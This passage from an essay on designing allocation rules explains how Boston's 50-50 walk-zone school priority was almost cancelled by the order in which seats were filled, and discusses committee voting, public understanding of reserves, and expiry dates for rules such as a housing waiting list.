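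The drawback is that C may lose because a few people happen to prefer Rule 2. If the committee votes, there may also be a cycle, in which every option loses to some other option, and the chair can then control the result by choosing the order of the votes. Applicants with time and contacts can lobby the members, and staff can influence them by choosing which simulations they see. The committee can make this harder by publishing the options it considered, who would gain under each, and the order in which it voted.

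Even an honest committee that consults widely may not get the rule it thinks it has chosen, because someone else usually fills in the details, as happened with Boston's school committee.

### Boston's 50-50 compromise

In the 1970s a court ordered Boston to desegregate its schools. When the city stopped using race to assign pupils in 1999, many people wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to keep the choice of schools further away. The school committee compromised by giving local children priority for half the seats at every school and opening the other half to everyone. Children counted as local if they lived in the school's walk zone, which extended for a mile, according to *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014).

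*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) explains how the order in which the city filled the seats almost cancelled this compromise. In its example, a school has 100 seats, 100 local applicants and 100 from elsewhere. Each child has a random lottery number, and local children hold half of the best 100 numbers.

| Order of processing | First 50 seats | Last 50 seats | Local children admitted |
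|---|---|---|---|
| No local priority | Lottery number only | Lottery number only | 50 |
| Local seats first | 50 local | 50 from elsewhere | 50 |
| Open seats first | 25 local, 25 from elsewhere | 50 local | 75 |

If the school fills the local seats first, those seats go to the 50 local children with the best lottery numbers, who would have got in anyway. The remaining local children have poor numbers, so they lose all the open seats to children from elsewhere. If the school fills the open seats first, some local children win those seats on their numbers alone, and the local seats then go to other local children who need the priority to get in.

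Boston filled the local seats first. Dur and colleagues reran the assignment under other rules, using the preferences families submitted from 2009 to 2012 and the city's lottery numbers. The table shows the share of applicants who would have got a place in their walk zone. K1 and K2 are kindergarten years.

| | No priority | Boston's system | Open seats first | Priority for every seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
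| K1 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| K2 | 47.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Grade 6 | 39.1% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 44.5% |

In K1, local priority on half the seats raised the local share by one percentage point. Filling the open seats first would have raised it by more than eight points without changing the 50-50 split. Dur and colleagues calculate that Boston's system had about the same effect as reserving 5 to 10% of seats and filling the open ones first. They describe it as closer to a 10-90 compromise than a 50-50 one.

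Boston's official policy suggested that local children should get more than half the seats, and Dur and colleagues are clear that the city did not mean to undermine the priority. This counts against defending the city's order by reading "half the seats" as a minimum, which local children did get in the example. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) quotes the policy's wording, "half of the seats at a given school are subject to walk zone preference", which gives the size of the reserve but not the order of processing.

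The discovery came out of a wider debate about schools that followed a call by Boston's mayor in January 2012 for children to attend schools closer to home. The city began a year of discussion, with more than 70 public meetings and over 3,000 parents. One puzzle was why local children consistently held only about half the places at popular schools, when they should have had half plus a share of the open seats. *Priorities vs. Precedence* reported the explanation in January 2013. The explanation surprised the researchers too, and as far as they knew, nobody had raised the processing order in a policy discussion about school choice before.

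Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn how little they had received. Supporters of choice wanted either to keep the order or to abolish the priority. In March 2013 the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing it because it had not worked as intended and a new system would already limit families to schools fairly close to home. *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston Main Report* describes the idea behind the new system, "Closest Types", which lets families rank their nearest schools plus some of the nearest with good test results. Boston adopted the new policy for the 2013–14 school year.

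A local family could reasonably complain that the city had abolished a priority it had never properly tried. Johnson answered that distance would now count in a different way. Either way, people learned from the discovery how the rule they were arguing about actually worked, and both sides changed their demands as a result.

The case also casts doubt on putting encodings to a public vote. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) studied the choices of 1,013 people in an American survey panel and found that people often ignore processing order, and so fail to distinguish a guaranteed minimum from places added to what a group would win anyway. They conclude that this misunderstanding can lead people to support policies that serve their interests badly. Boston's parents might easily have voted for the wrong order. A ballot paper that listed the expected results, such as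 50 or 75 local children, would help more than one that described the procedure.

### Rules that expire

Minimalist Market Design dates Boston's flawed implementation to 2005–2013 and leaves open whether the same problem existed earlier. An expiry date on a rule forces the authority to review it, as the lung network's Board will have to do before its emergency change expires. A and C would get another hearing without having to prove that the rule wronged them, and B's supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. By then the council would also know how the rule had worked in practice.

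A deadline doesn't guarantee a useful review. Boston considered redrawing its school zones in 2009 and still missed the problem with the processing order. The researchers found it by comparing the system's results with those that other rules would have produced. The council would need to make the same comparison for its waiting list and give applicants the results before the debate.

Reopening a rule can harm people who have planned around it. B may have turned down a poor flat last year because, after five years of waiting, B was about to get a better one. If the council switches to ranking applicants by severity alone, B drops from first place to last. The council could keep counting the years that existing applicants have already waited, but B would then still rank above A, and A would not benefit from the change until B had a home. Giving notice of the change is fairer to both, although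 it leaves A waiting longer under a rule the council has decided to replace.

Expiry dates are also open to manipulation. Each renewal is a new chance to lobby, which suits organised groups better than families in temporary housing. If the old rule returns automatically when nobody acts, its supporters only need to delay the vote, and if the current rule continues instead, the expiry date has little effect.

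The council could correct errors at once but reopen value judgements only at set review dates. If the software fills homes in an order that nobody chose, or adds the wrong column, waiting for the review date would only produce more wrong results. The weight on waiting time is a value judgement that new evidence may not settle, and applicants need to know what it is. If people typically wait four years for a home, reopening the weight every year would leave them guessing for most of that time. Fixing it for about four years would let most of them plan and still give A and C a date on which to argue again.
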